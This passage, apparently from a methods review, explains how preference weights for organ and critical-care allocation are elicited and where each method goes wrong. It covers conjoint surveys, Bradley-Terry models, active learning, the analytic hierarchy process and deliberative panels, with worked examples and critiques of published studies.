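| Diseases that reduce quality of life | severe, moderate or none | 4.2 / 9.0 for moderate over severe | 9 / 12 |

The clearest difference is over age, which would get about twice as much weight from professionals as from patients.

The weights depend on the ranges used in the survey. If the longest wait in the survey had been five years and the coefficients had stayed the same, the patients' weight for waiting time would have fallen from 21 to about 11, although a year of waiting would be worth as much as before. A score that uses a weight from a conjoint survey therefore also has to use the range it was measured on. An analyst who applies the 21 points to a scale that ends at five years nearly doubles the value of each year of waiting.

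Some of the exchange rates also go beyond the evidence. Patients' answers imply that having a moderate rather than a severe life-shortening disease is worth 15.3 years of waiting, but no question involved a wait of more than ten years. The figure depends on the assumption that the eleventh year matters as much as the first. The survey shows only that, within the range tested, no difference in waiting time made up for a severe disease. There is also a conflict in the paper's statistics on diseases that reduce quality of life. The 95% intervals, 3.1 to 5.2 years for patients and 5.4 to 12.6 for professionals, don't overlap, but the reported test shows no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.98), so at least one of these results must be wrong.

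Researchers can estimate a separate coefficient for each level instead of assuming a straight line. In the German survey, gaining ten years of life instead of five added 0.50 to a candidate's value, and gaining fifteen added 0.52. The estimates also give a rating scale as well as a weight, with five years rated 0, ten years 0.95 and fifteen years 1. A straight line from five to fifteen years would rate the ten-year candidate at only 0.5.

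Clark and colleagues thought an allocation policy could in principle rely on such numbers and would be more transparent if it did. They advised against this because a mechanical formula would displace other valid evidence.

### Why coefficients from two surveys can't be compared directly

Noisy answers make all the estimated coefficients smaller. If respondents are tired or confused, their choices move towards 50–50, and the model can fit this only by shrinking every β. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* shows that a survey estimates β multiplied by σ, a scale factor that is larger when the answers are more consistent. The data from a single survey can't separate the two, so most models set σ to 1.

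Suppose that a survey of clinicians about the invented score gave coefficients of 1.8 for urgency, 2.4 for expected benefit, 1.2 for waiting time and 0.6 for being hard to match. These add up to 6.0, so the clinicians' weights are 30, 40, 20 and 10. They give urgency less relative weight than the public does, even though their coefficient for it is higher than the public's 1.6. The coefficient is higher because they answered more consistently.

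Turning coefficients into weights or exchange rates removes the scale factor, because that factor multiplies the numerator and denominator equally. Another check is to plot one group's coefficients against the other's. If the groups differ only in noise, the points should lie close to a straight line through the origin.

Exchange rates depend on the attribute chosen as the currency. Clark and colleagues conclude that carers value avoiding severe life-shortening disease more than patients do, because avoiding it offset 16.8 years of waiting for carers and 15.3 for patients. But the carers' coefficient for disease was smaller than the patients' (0.48 against 0.68). Their ratio was higher only because their coefficient for waiting time was smaller by an even greater proportion. Carers may mind waiting less, but with 41 carers and an interval from 2.7 to 30.9 years, the difference in ratios may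 be due to chance.

Noise can also vary within a survey, between people or between easy and hard questions. *Preferred Attributes of Care Pathways for Obstructive Sleep Apnoea* uses a heteroscedastic logit, a model that estimates this variation, to test whether respondents were equally consistent. According to *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, most published studies of differences between respondents have not controlled for variation in noise, so some reported differences in values may be differences in attention.

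### When respondents disagree

The 41% share for P could mean that each respondent is torn and leans slightly towards Q, or that about four in ten firmly believe P should come first. The basic logit model can't distinguish these cases because it gives everyone the same coefficients.

Mixed logit lets the coefficients vary from person to person and estimates the mean and spread of each. It can also account for similarities among one person's answers, which is partly why the PAraDOx researchers planned to use it. The choice of model can reverse a finding. In *Beyond the Average*, a survey about surgery for ulcerative colitis, the basic model indicated that patients liked the option of staying on medication, but mixed logit showed that they disliked it on average, with very wide differences between individuals.

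The assumed shape of the spread needs checking. If the urgency coefficient had a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1, a normal curve would imply that about 5% of respondents want the less urgent patient to come first, even if none of them do.

Latent class models sort respondents into a few groups, each with its own coefficients. They are useful when opinion is divided into camps. Suppose half the respondents hold the weights 70, 0, 20 and 10, and the other half hold 10, 60, 20 and 10. The average is 40, 30, 20 and 10, which nobody holds. The urgency camp would give the organ to P by 66 points to 51, and the benefit camp would give it to Q by 75 to 42.

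The German survey of patients and relatives found two such groups. The first decided almost entirely by whether the candidate followed medical instructions. The second also gave weight to quality of life, age and social support, but showed no preference for candidates who would gain more years of life. The first group contained more people still waiting for an organ.

### When a sum misdescribes what people want

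In all these models, a high rating on one attribute can make up for a low rating on another. In the invented example, a third patient, R, has the highest possible ratings for urgency, waiting time and being hard to match, but would gain no years of life from the transplant. R scores 70 points and goes ahead of Q, who scores 63. Few people would want to give an organ to someone who gains no life from it, but no set of weights can express that as long as urgency, waiting time and being hard to match together count for more than expected benefit.

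One remedy is to add an interaction term, the product of two ratings such as urgency × expected benefit, with its own coefficient, so that urgency counts for more when the transplant would do more good. The survey must then include questions that can distinguish this effect from those of the individual ratings, which a main-effects design does not provide. Another remedy is to keep the sum and require every candidate to meet a minimum benefit.

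Interactions with respondents' own characteristics work the same way and can explain disagreement that mixed logit only measures. In *Beyond the Average*, patients varied in how much they cared about fertility, and a single term for whether they planned to have children accounted for all of that variation.

Some respondents don't trade one attribute off against another. Sullivan (2020), in *Eliciting Preferences over Life and Death*, asked 311 online participants which of two patients should get a kidney transplant, given how long each would live with and without it. Only 4.5% always chose the patient who would die first without the transplant, and 80% responded to the total survival time when the gain was large enough. But many chose the patient who would live longer after the transplant and ignored how long each would live without it. Sullivan suggests they cared about making good use of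 the organ. A logit model would give this group a very large coefficient for survival after transplant and a coefficient of zero for survival without it. Averaging them with everyone else would understate how much the others cared about need.

People may also resist particular exchanges, such as lives for money. In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) asked 651 Dutch adults to choose between transplant policies that differed in deaths on the waiting list, patients' quality of life and the monthly health insurance premium. Their model subtracts a fixed penalty from the usual weighted sum whenever a policy saves money but leads to more deaths or worse quality of life. In the group that received no special instructions, the average penalty was close to zero, but it combined two opposite reactions. Religious respondents would have paid €3.79 a month to avoid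 such a trade, while the figure for non-religious respondents was minus €2.90, meaning that they favoured it.

### Does the public put urgency first?

Two large surveys of the public reached nearly opposite conclusions about urgency. *Community preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* (Howard, Jan and colleagues, 2015) asked each of 2,051 people from an Australian online panel to choose between two patients 30 times. A patient who could live one year longer without a transplant needed 1.49 more years of life after it to have the same priority. Under a rule that ranks patients purely by years gained, as the British liver scheme tries to do, that patient would need exactly one more year. The respondents therefore gave need about one and a half times as much weight as such a rule does, and the researchers warn that favouring patients with high predicted survival may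 go against the community's wishes.

In Germany, Oedingen and colleagues followed their focus groups with a 2021 survey of 1,028 members of the public, who each chose between patients in eight pairs. The most influential factors were good quality of life after the transplant, youth and having played no part in causing the illness. Life-years gained and donor registration had less influence. The researchers concluded that medical urgency was of minor importance and that the public leaned towards a utilitarian model.

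The Australian result is better evidence about urgency, because respondents saw how long each patient would live without a transplant. The German survey described a patient's chance of receiving another organ offer, which had no significant effect on choices. Respondents may not have realised that a low chance could mean death, and participants in the survey's focus groups had wanted urgent patients to come first. National differences may also explain part of the gap.

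One weakness of the Australian survey is that comparing 30 pairs of patients, each described by at least a dozen details, is tiring. The survey found that every attribute mattered except sex and diabetes, but with more than 60,000 choices even a tiny preference becomes statistically significant, so some of those attributes may have mattered very little.

Some conjoint surveys about transplants measure patients' preferences about their own treatment rather than their views on allocation. Wu, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Do Patients Think it's Worth Waiting for a Kidney?*, asked American patients on the waiting list whether they would accept a lower-quality kidney to avoid a long wait. The patients' answers could help to design the way offers are made, but they don't show who patients think should come first.

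### How the method goes wrong

**One attribute can dominate the choices.** In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, fetal safety received 71% of the total weight when the researchers computed weights from doctors' choices, but only 16% when the doctors rated the attributes directly. People tend to rate everything as important when they don't have to trade one attribute against another, so the true weight of fetal safety is probably well above 16%. But when one attribute decides nearly every question, the choices reveal little about the others, and their weights are unreliable.

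The German patient survey comes close to this. A candidate who rarely followed medical instructions scored 2.5 lower than one who always did, so respondents would choose that candidate only about 8% of the time if the two were otherwise identical. Raising both the gain in life from five years to fifteen and quality of life from bad to good would add only about 1.8 in total (or 1.9, using the abstract's figure for quality of life). A follow-up survey with a milder lapse as the worst level would show more about how people weigh the other attributes against each other.

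The choice of levels can distort the weights. An attribute can dominate if its levels cover a very wide range, or seem not to matter if the range is very narrow. The German patients saw waits of three weeks to three years and ignored them, whereas an earlier experiment with kidney waits of three, five and eight years found a clear effect. The levels should span the differences found among real candidates. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* also cites evidence that an attribute seems more important when it has more levels than the others. In the German survey, age had four levels and social support had two, which may have made age seem more important.

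**Respondents skip attributes.** A coefficient near zero can mean that people considered the attribute and didn't care, or that they never read it. Possible signs of skipping are a latent class that barely responds to most attributes and a large gap between an attribute's rated importance and its effect on choices. In the German survey, the ratings were consistent with the choices. Waiting time was the only attribute that respondents most often rated "less important", so its lack of effect was probably not due to careless reading.

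The framing of a survey can change the weights it produces. Smeele and colleagues showed some respondents a short script that explained that people often choose differently in hypothetical situations and asked them to think about what else the money could buy. Without the script, people would pay €3.72 a month to prevent 100 deaths among 2,000 waiting patients. With it, they would pay €0.93 less, or €1.33 less if a follow-up question reinforced the message. What they would pay for better quality of life hardly changed, so the script changed the relative weight of saving lives and improving them, not just how noisy the answers were.

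That exchange rate was strange even without the script. Respondents who didn't see the script would pay €21.09 to raise patients' quality of life from moderate to good, as much as they would pay to prevent about 570 deaths. With the script, the equivalent was roughly 750 deaths. Few people would probably accept either trade if it were put to them this way. Quality of life had only two levels, and the step from "moderate" to "good" may have looked large next to a column of numbers. Working out the exchange rates and showing them to respondents is an easy way to catch such results before they become weights.

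**Hypothetical choices may not match real ones.** Sullivan tested this by telling participants that one of them would decide which of two real cats with kidney failure received $12,000 towards a transplant. 46% allocated the transplant differently than in their earlier hypothetical answers about cats, but the changes largely cancelled out and the group's overall preferences stayed the same. If that holds for human patients, a hypothetical survey can give reasonable average weights even though many individual answers are unreliable.

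## Pairwise comparisons of patients and of criteria

"Pairwise comparison" refers to two methods. In one, people see two patients and choose which should get an organ. In the other, people see two criteria, such as urgency and waiting time, and judge which is more important and by how much. Both methods produce numbers that look like weights, but comparing patients measures how often people would put one patient ahead of another, while comparing criteria measures how important people think each criterion is in the abstract.

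### The Bradley-Terry model

Conjoint surveys also use pairs of patients, and their analysts estimate a coefficient for each attribute. The Bradley-Terry model instead gives each patient profile, meaning a complete description of a patient, a single number called its strength. If profile i has strength pᵢ and profile j has strength pⱼ, the chance that a respondent chooses i is

Pr(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

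A profile with strength 3 therefore wins 75% of its comparisons with a profile of strength 1. Doubling every strength does not change the predictions, so analysts usually fix one profile's strength at 1.

This is the logit model with a separate value V for each profile, because each profile's strength is e^V. In the invented survey, Q's value was 0.36 higher than P's. If Q's strength is 1, P's is e^−0.36, or about 0.70, and the share of respondents choosing P is 0.70 / 1.70, or 41%, as before.

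Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fitting with three patients and 100 choices between each pair. People choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting strengths are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The fit isn't exact because the model has only two free numbers to match three results.

### The kidney exchange study

Freedman and colleagues asked 100 paid online participants to name four traits that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to, so that they could choose which traits to include. Participants named age 80 times as a trait to consider and 10 times as one not to. They named health problems linked to behaviour, such as diet or drug use, 53 times for and 5 against, and other health problems 44 times for and 9 against. Having dependants came next, with only 18 for and 5 against, so the researchers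 kept the top three. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

The researchers gave each trait two levels, which makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Each of 289 new participants judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices. Half of the participants saw each pair in reverse order on the screen, so that a habit of picking the upper patient would not favour any profile.

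| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other major health problems | Share of comparisons won | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 94.0% | 1 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
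| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The first profile has more than four times the strength of the second, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. The ratio reflects how much people agree on which patient to save. If everyone thought a 30-year-old should come just ahead of an otherwise identical 31-year-old, the younger patient would win every comparison and the fitted ratio would grow without limit, even if nobody thought the difference mattered much.

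The researchers also fitted a version in which each trait has its own effect on strength. Being 70 multiplies a profile's strength by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29. The published table appears to have three pairs of rows swapped, because its figures multiply out correctly only when those rows are switched back. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and scaling that sum to 100 gives weights of 42.6 for age, 35.7 for drinking and 21.7 for skin cancer. As in a conjoint survey, these weights apply only to the levels tested.

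Because each profile has its own strength, we can check whether a sum fairly describes what people want. If a sum were exact, skin cancer would reduce every patient's strength by the same proportion. Instead, it cuts strength to about 24% of its level without skin cancer for young light drinkers and old heavy drinkers, and to about 35% for the other two groups. A sum is therefore a reasonable approximation here.

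Participants had compared one patient with one other, never one patient with two, so the researchers did not let the strengths override the number of transplants. The first run of their algorithm finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. The second run considers only sets of trades that reach this number and picks the set whose patients have the highest total strength.

For example, suppose a pair with a type A patient and a type B donor could trade with either of two pairs that have a type B patient and a type A donor. Two patients get kidneys either way, so the strengths determine which type B patient does not get one. If the algorithm must choose between a three-way trade and a two-way trade, it takes the three-way trade whoever the patients are.

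Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, assuming that half of the planned transplants would fall through. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of the patients in every profile. Using the strengths as tie-breakers left the overall share about the same, but patients with the top profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all the change affected pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, who have few possible partners. The other pairs were matched at roughly the same high rate under both algorithms.

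The researchers then replaced the strengths with evenly spaced numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998, down to 0.993), and the matches hardly changed. When a tie is between two individual patients, only their order matters, but the exact numbers can matter when a tie is between groups. For example, the top and bottom profiles together outweigh the second and third under the original strengths, 1.003 to 0.339, but total slightly less under the evenly spaced numbers, 1.993 to 1.997. Ties like this evidently made little difference in the simulated exchange.

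This result doesn't justify rough weights in a composite score. Ranking the profiles is enough to decide between any two patients, but the invented score showed that ranking the attributes by weight is not.

Ranking every profile directly also quickly becomes impractical. Four attributes with three levels each make 81 profiles and 3,240 pairs. Freedman and colleagues accept that a real exchange would need more than two ages. A designer would then have to rely on attribute weights, whose exact sizes matter. Giving each profile a single strength also hides disagreement between respondents, which a follow-up study examined.

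### What a choice between two patients leaves out

Some views about fairness concern the rule as a whole. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of wanting a rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately. In organ allocation, someone might want hard-to-match patients to receive transplants at the same rate as everyone else. This person's choice between P and Q depends on how hard-to-match patients fare in all the other cases, which the question doesn't describe. Flanigan and Si show that a researcher cannot infer the strongest views of this kind from answers to such questions, even if the researcher knows that respondents may hold them.

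Respondents may also hold conflicting priorities. If they have to choose, their answers don't show whether they were torn or sure. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting respondents say they could not decide considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. But simulated respondents report indecision honestly, and real ones may use the option to avoid uncomfortable choices, as Clark and colleagues feared. A pilot that offers the option to half the respondents would show how often this happens.

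### Active learning

In active learning, a computer chooses each question based on the respondent's earlier answers. Suppose someone cares only about urgency and expected benefit, so the weight for urgency could be anywhere from 0 to 100 and benefit gets the rest. A good first question is whether to choose a patient rated 0.8 for urgency and 0.4 for benefit, or one rated 0.4 for urgency and 0.8 for benefit. If the respondent chooses the more urgent patient, their weight for urgency is above 50.

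The next question can test whether the weight on urgency is above 75 by offering a choice between a patient rated 0.6 for urgency and 0.3 for benefit and one rated 0.5 for urgency and 0.6 for benefit. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers narrow it to less than one point. Random questions are less efficient because earlier answers have already settled many of them. For example, testing whether the weight is above 30 is useless once it is known to be above 50.

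With more attributes, each answer rules out a region of possible weights instead of half a line. Zilberstein and colleagues used a method of this kind for heart allocation, asking people to compare overall results of the system, such as survival on the waiting list. In simulations with six results to weigh, 250 random questions were not enough to reach the required precision. The 26 real respondents needed about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Others gave up after about eight questions on average, and the researchers excluded them, so the weights describe only people who finished.

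Each respondent then answered ten random check questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call". Thirteen respondents had also explained their choices in writing. The researchers gave language models these explanations along with the earlier answers. The best model predicted 79.2% of those respondents' check answers, while the weighted sum predicted 82.3%. The gap is four answers out of 130, which is too small to show that the weighted sum is better, but the explanations didn't add anything important that it had missed.

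Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) ran a direct test with real people in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They wanted to find the policy each person would most favour for allocating critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. They generated 25 policies that scored patients by age and days waited, and simulated each with British data from April to July 2020. Respondents saw the results: life-years saved, overall survival, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

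Each of the 193 respondents answered ten questions chosen by active learning and ten chosen at random, with some unrelated puzzles in between. Half started with the random questions. The active method picked the question that would most improve the recommended policy's value under the least favourable weights still consistent with the person's answers. It also allowed for some inconsistent answers. At the end, each person chose between the policies recommended from the active and the random questions, without knowing which was which.

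Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 chose the policy from the active questions and 61, about two in five, chose the one from the random questions. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. Respondents spent an average of six and a half minutes on the whole survey, including the puzzles, which leaves less than 19 seconds for each of the 21 comparisons. Each comparison showed 14 results on each side, so many people probably looked at only a few of the numbers.

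Active learning can also do worse than random questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated respondents with known weights and asked them up to 50 questions. They compared random questions with two active methods. One picks the pair closest to a tie under the current best estimate. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks the probability of each possible set of weights and picks the pair whose answer should be most informative.

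The first test made respondents change their minds partway through. With five attributes, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, or did worse, because answers given before the change had steered them towards questions that no longer mattered.

The advantage also shrank when respondents did not use a simple weighted sum. Some followed if-then rules, some let the importance of one trait depend on another, and some used traits that the survey left out. In these cases, active learning efficiently finds the best weighted sum, but no weighted sum describes the respondent well.

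The Bayesian method still beat random questions when respondents had stable weights but made mistakes on close calls, but active learning gave almost no advantage when their weights varied from one question to the next.

These simulations can't show how often real respondents behave in each way. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that people answering questions about kidney patients change their answers more often when a choice is difficult, and active learning tends to pick difficult choices. A sensible precaution is to include some random questions and repeat a few earlier ones. If the fitted weights predict answers to the random questions badly, or the repeated answers change, the short list of questions has not produced reliable weights.

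### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977, people compare criteria instead of patients. The American transplant network uses this process to develop its composite scores. According to instructions quoted by Zilberstein and colleagues, the network asks participants which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, is more important "if all else is considered equal".

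The respondent gives each pair of criteria a number from 1 to 9. A 1 means the two are equally important, 3 that one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. Even numbers are for judgements in between. Suppose someone gives urgency a 2 over expected benefit and a 4 over waiting time, and gives expected benefit a 4 over waiting time. The analyst puts these judgements in a matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and the reciprocal of each judgement in the opposite cell.

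| | Urgency | Expected benefit | Waiting time | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 55 |
| Expected benefit | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 34 |
| Waiting time | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 | 11 |

To get the weights, the analyst multiplies the three judgements in each row, takes the cube root and scales the results to add up to 100. Saaty's method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of weights that the matrix multiplies by a single constant, λ. With three criteria, both calculations give the same weights. For a group, analysts usually combine the members' judgements with a geometric mean before calculating the weights, so a 4 from one person and a 1/4 from another average to 1.

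The respondent's three judgements are not fully consistent. If urgency is twice as important as expected benefit, and expected benefit is four times as important as waiting time, then urgency should be eight times as important as waiting time, but the respondent said four. The consistency ratio measures the size of such inconsistencies.

1. Multiply the urgency row by the weights, written as fractions of 1: 1 × 0.5469 + 2 × 0.3445 + 4 × 0.1085 = 1.670. Dividing by urgency's own weight, 0.5469, gives λ, about 3.054. The other rows give the same figure.
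2. For perfectly consistent judgements, λ equals the number of criteria, n. The consistency index is (λ − n) / (n − 1), which here is 0.054 / 2, or 0.027.
3. Divide by the average index for matrices filled with random judgements, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. The consistency ratio is about 0.05.

By convention, a ratio below 0.10 is acceptable. The check is good at catching slips. If the respondent had entered 1/4 instead of 4 for urgency over waiting time, the ratio would have been about 1.3. But the check can't show whether someone has thought about the questions, because a person who marks every pair as equal gets a perfect ratio of zero.

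A good ratio doesn't make the weights precise either. If we leave out being hard to match and use weights of 55, 34 and 11, P beats Q by 63.1 points to 61.4. If the respondent had called urgency and expected benefit equally important instead of giving urgency a 2, the weights would have been about 44, 44 and 11. Q would then have won by 65.6 to 58.9, and the judgements would have been perfectly consistent. The smallest possible change to one answer therefore gives the organ to a different patient, and the respondent has no way to foresee this.

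The question is also ambiguous unless it states the range each criterion covers. *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020), from the American network OPTN, reports that the lung committee's exercise defined survival after transplant as survival for one year. Members said they would have answered differently about long-term survival, and the chair pointed out that nearly all recipients survive the first year, so one-year survival does little to distinguish between candidates.

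Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, criticise the phrase "all else being equal" because medical factors often go together and people can't judge them in isolation. The objection is only partly convincing, since a composite score also counts each attribute separately. Someone might give urgency less weight because they assume urgent patients do badly after surgery, which would count survival twice if the score already includes it. Conjoint surveys reduce this problem by stating the other traits.

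Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that people may answer strategically. Staff at small rural hospitals gain if organs can travel farther, and staff at urban hospitals lose, so each group has a reason to exaggerate. Exaggerating is particularly easy in the analytic hierarchy process, where a respondent can give a favoured criterion the maximum score of 9 in every comparison.

Their other example is weaker. A tentative heart survey produced a weight of 13.9% for having been a living donor, which they connect to candidates and families overweighting traits that would help them. But very few heart candidates have donated an organ, so most respondents had nothing to gain. They seem more likely to have sincerely wanted to reward donors, and one member of the lung committee defended such priority as morally fair.

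### Burden, transparency and knowing what a weight will do

The analytic hierarchy process needs the fewest questions when there are few criteria. It asks one question about each pair, so the four attributes of the invented score need six questions and the six in the lung exercise need 15. Conjoint surveys often ask eight to 30. But the number of pairs grows quickly as criteria are added, and the 29 principles in the Australian survey by Sypek and colleagues would make 406. A conjoint survey can divide its questions among many people, because the analyst usually estimates weights for a group rather than for each person.

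A method that asks fewer questions isn't necessarily easier for patients. Staff at the American network, OPTN, considered a conjoint survey for lung allocation but decided that the method works less well with patients. OPTN also reports a committee member's account that some patients found the analytic hierarchy process stressful and felt they were "playing God". Large groups of British and German patients have completed conjoint surveys, so the staff's reason for rejecting the method looks doubtful. A small trial that gave each method to half of a group of patients would be a better basis for the choice.

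Weights from the analytic hierarchy process are easier to check than weights from a conjoint survey. Anyone with a respondent's answers can recalculate that person's weights with a calculator. Checking conjoint weights takes statistical software, and the result depends on assumptions about noise and about differences between respondents. If the survey used active learning, an outsider also needs to know how the computer chose the questions.

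Respondents can check the arithmetic and still not know what their weights will do. The lung committee learned this when staff converted its answers into exchange rates. The answers implied that one day less of expected survival on the waiting list was worth as much as being 47 nautical miles closer to the donor hospital. Under the policy then in force, the figure was 1.2 miles. One member found the distance figures unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the comparisons had included numbers. Participants in the kidney exercise had no final score to look at because the committee was still converting attributes into points, as OPTN (2022) explains.

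People who choose between patients at least see who gets the organ in each pair. They still don't see the weights derived from their answers, or how those weights will rank patients who weren't in the survey. Whichever method the organisers use, they can fix much of this by applying the fitted weights to real past candidates, showing respondents the ranked list and the exchange rates, and letting them revise their answers. A respondent who had given urgency a 2 over expected benefit would then see P narrowly beat Q, and could decide whether that was right.

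Anagnostides and colleagues would avoid the problem by asking people only which results they want and letting a computer set the weights. In the heart survey by Zilberstein and colleagues, for example, one comparison offered 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, along with other changes, including 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. People can understand figures like these without knowing how a score works. But the options were hypothetical combinations of results that might not be achievable under any allocation rule, whereas Johnston and colleagues used results from policies they had simulated. Respondents may also accept the totals without seeing which patients would move down the list to produce them.

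## Deliberative panels: weights and principles reached through discussion

Members of a deliberative panel spend hours or days learning about a question and discussing it before they answer. Unlike people filling in a survey, they can ask what a criterion means, hear why others would choose differently, and change their minds. *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (Kuylen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a London panel on who should get an intensive care bed during the pandemic. Members first saw "first come, first served" as the simplest and fairest rule, and a quick survey would have recorded only that reaction. As they talked, some pointed out that better-off people tend to reach a doctor sooner, and others that the bed might go to someone with almost no chance of surviving.

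Panels are better suited to questions of value than to technical ones. The National Academies' *Engaging the Public in Critical Disaster Planning and Decision Making* (2013) notes that most citizens can't assess a clinical severity score but are very capable of discussing whether doctors should ever take a ventilator away from a patient.

### How a panel works

Organisers can invite people at random or fill quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of an invitation, but the people who accept tend to have more time and interest, so many organisers combine the two methods. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges which treatments England's health service should fund, did this for its Citizens Council, a standing panel of 30 members of the public. A specialist company advertised for applicants, then used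 random selection and telephone interviews to assemble a cross-section of the population, according to Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament. Members served for three years (Watts, 2006, *Inequalities in Health*).

Members then receive a briefing and discuss it in small groups. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) describes 15 half-day forums across Maryland, with 324 participants, on how to allocate ventilators in a severe flu pandemic. Participants received a document in advance setting out the scenario, the limits of ventilators and six possible principles. After a half-hour talk, groups of five to nine, each led by a facilitator, spent an hour on who should get a ventilator and 45 minutes on whether doctors should ever take one from a patient who needs it to survive. Each group then put a question to a panel of experts, whom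 the organisers had told to stick to facts. Participants filled in the same survey before and after.

Some panels also hear from people affected by the decision, as witnesses or as panel members. In Maryland, 41% of the lay participants had been on a ventilator or were close to someone who had. When the Citizens Council discussed drug education, one member told the others about a son who used drugs heavily and said the family could not get help.

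Deliberative panels can produce several kinds of output. Participants in the Maryland forums rated the six principles and chose which to apply first. The Citizens Council voted on specific questions. Members of the London panel combined principles into rules with exceptions. An online Canadian panel, described in *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care*, looked for the conditions that would make a triage protocol acceptable. Panels can also veto a criterion or, rarely, agree on numerical weights.

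### Saving lives, saving life-years and removing ventilators

Biddison and colleagues held separate forums for the public and for health and disaster professionals, so that laypeople would not defer to experts. The table shows the percentages for each group after discussion.

| Principle | Use often or always: public / professionals | Apply first: public / professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to survive the current illness | 69 / 77 | 35 / 23 |
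| Likely to live longest after recovery | 50 / 74 | 29 / 55 |
| Value to others in a pandemic | 48 / 47 | 19 / 13 |
| Has lived through fewer stages of life | 31 / 25 | 3 / 3 |
| First come, first served | 24 / 14 | 12 / 4 |
| Lottery | 2 / 10 | 1 / 3 |

Both groups wanted to save lives, but the professionals were much keener on counting the years each survivor would gain. Neither group wanted survival to be the only consideration.

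Nearly half of the participants wanted to use "value to others" often or always, but the discussions also showed that they disagreed about what it meant. Some meant people who could help during the pandemic, while others meant people who could help rebuild society afterwards. A designer who gave points for this based on the survey would have had no agreed way to rate anyone.

During the forum, 122 people, about half of those who answered both times, changed their answer on whether doctors should remove a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Biddison and colleagues published only the final answers, so the changes may have gone mostly one way or largely cancelled out. At the end, 58% of the public and 79% of the professionals thought doctors should sometimes do it.

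The people who opposed removal may not have realised that their view leads to first come, first served, which only 21% of all participants wanted to use often or always. If doctors never take a ventilator away, new patients get none once all are in use, however good their chances. Organisers could point out this kind of conflict during the session and ask members which view they would give up.

### Whether age should count

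The London panel had 22 members and met online for four two-hour workshops in August and September 2020. Short videos introduced four principles. "Fair innings" favours the young so they can reach later stages of life. "Life projects" favours the young and middle-aged so they can raise children and build careers. The egalitarian principle treats everyone alike, by lottery or first come, first served. The fourth principle maximises the years of life saved.

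Panel members firmly rejected fair innings and life projects throughout, and they also disliked lotteries. Most preferred saving the most lives to saving the most years of life. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of surviving and another has a 60% chance, and that if they survive, the first would live five more years and the second thirty. Counting lives favours the first patient, by 0.8 expected lives to 0.6, while counting years favours the second, by 18 expected years to 4.

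The ethicist Julian Savulescu and colleagues argued that this distinction doesn't help, because older COVID-19 patients were also less likely to survive, so a rule based on survival disadvantages them too. Kuylen and colleagues reply that life expectancy is tied to age almost by definition, whereas survival depends on the disease. They add that their panel members valued each life saved equally, however long it would last. The second reply is stronger because it gives a reason to count lives even when both rules would put older patients last.

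The members' votes seem to support a different conclusion, but the survey had no option for prioritising the best chance of survival. *Resource allocation, age and COVID-19* (Carroll, Juliette and Cooper, 2020) prints every member's survey answers. Among the 21 people who answered both the first and last surveys, support for prioritising "the longest life expectancy" rose from 2 to 12, and support for not prioritising anyone by personal characteristics fell from 12 to 7. One member who chose life expectancy wrote that priority should go to those most likely to survive treatment. Another, who chose not to prioritise anyone, wanted to save the greatest number of lives regardless of age. An analyst who used only the votes would have given points for life expectancy instead of the chance of survival.

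Half of the rise in support for life expectancy came after the first workshop, which was mainly presentations and first reactions. Five of the 21 participants still changed their answer in the two days between the last two surveys. Discussion can also leave people less sure. *Priority setting of ICU resources in an influenza pandemic*, a study of Canadian town halls, quotes a participant who started with clear views and ended up "completely confused".

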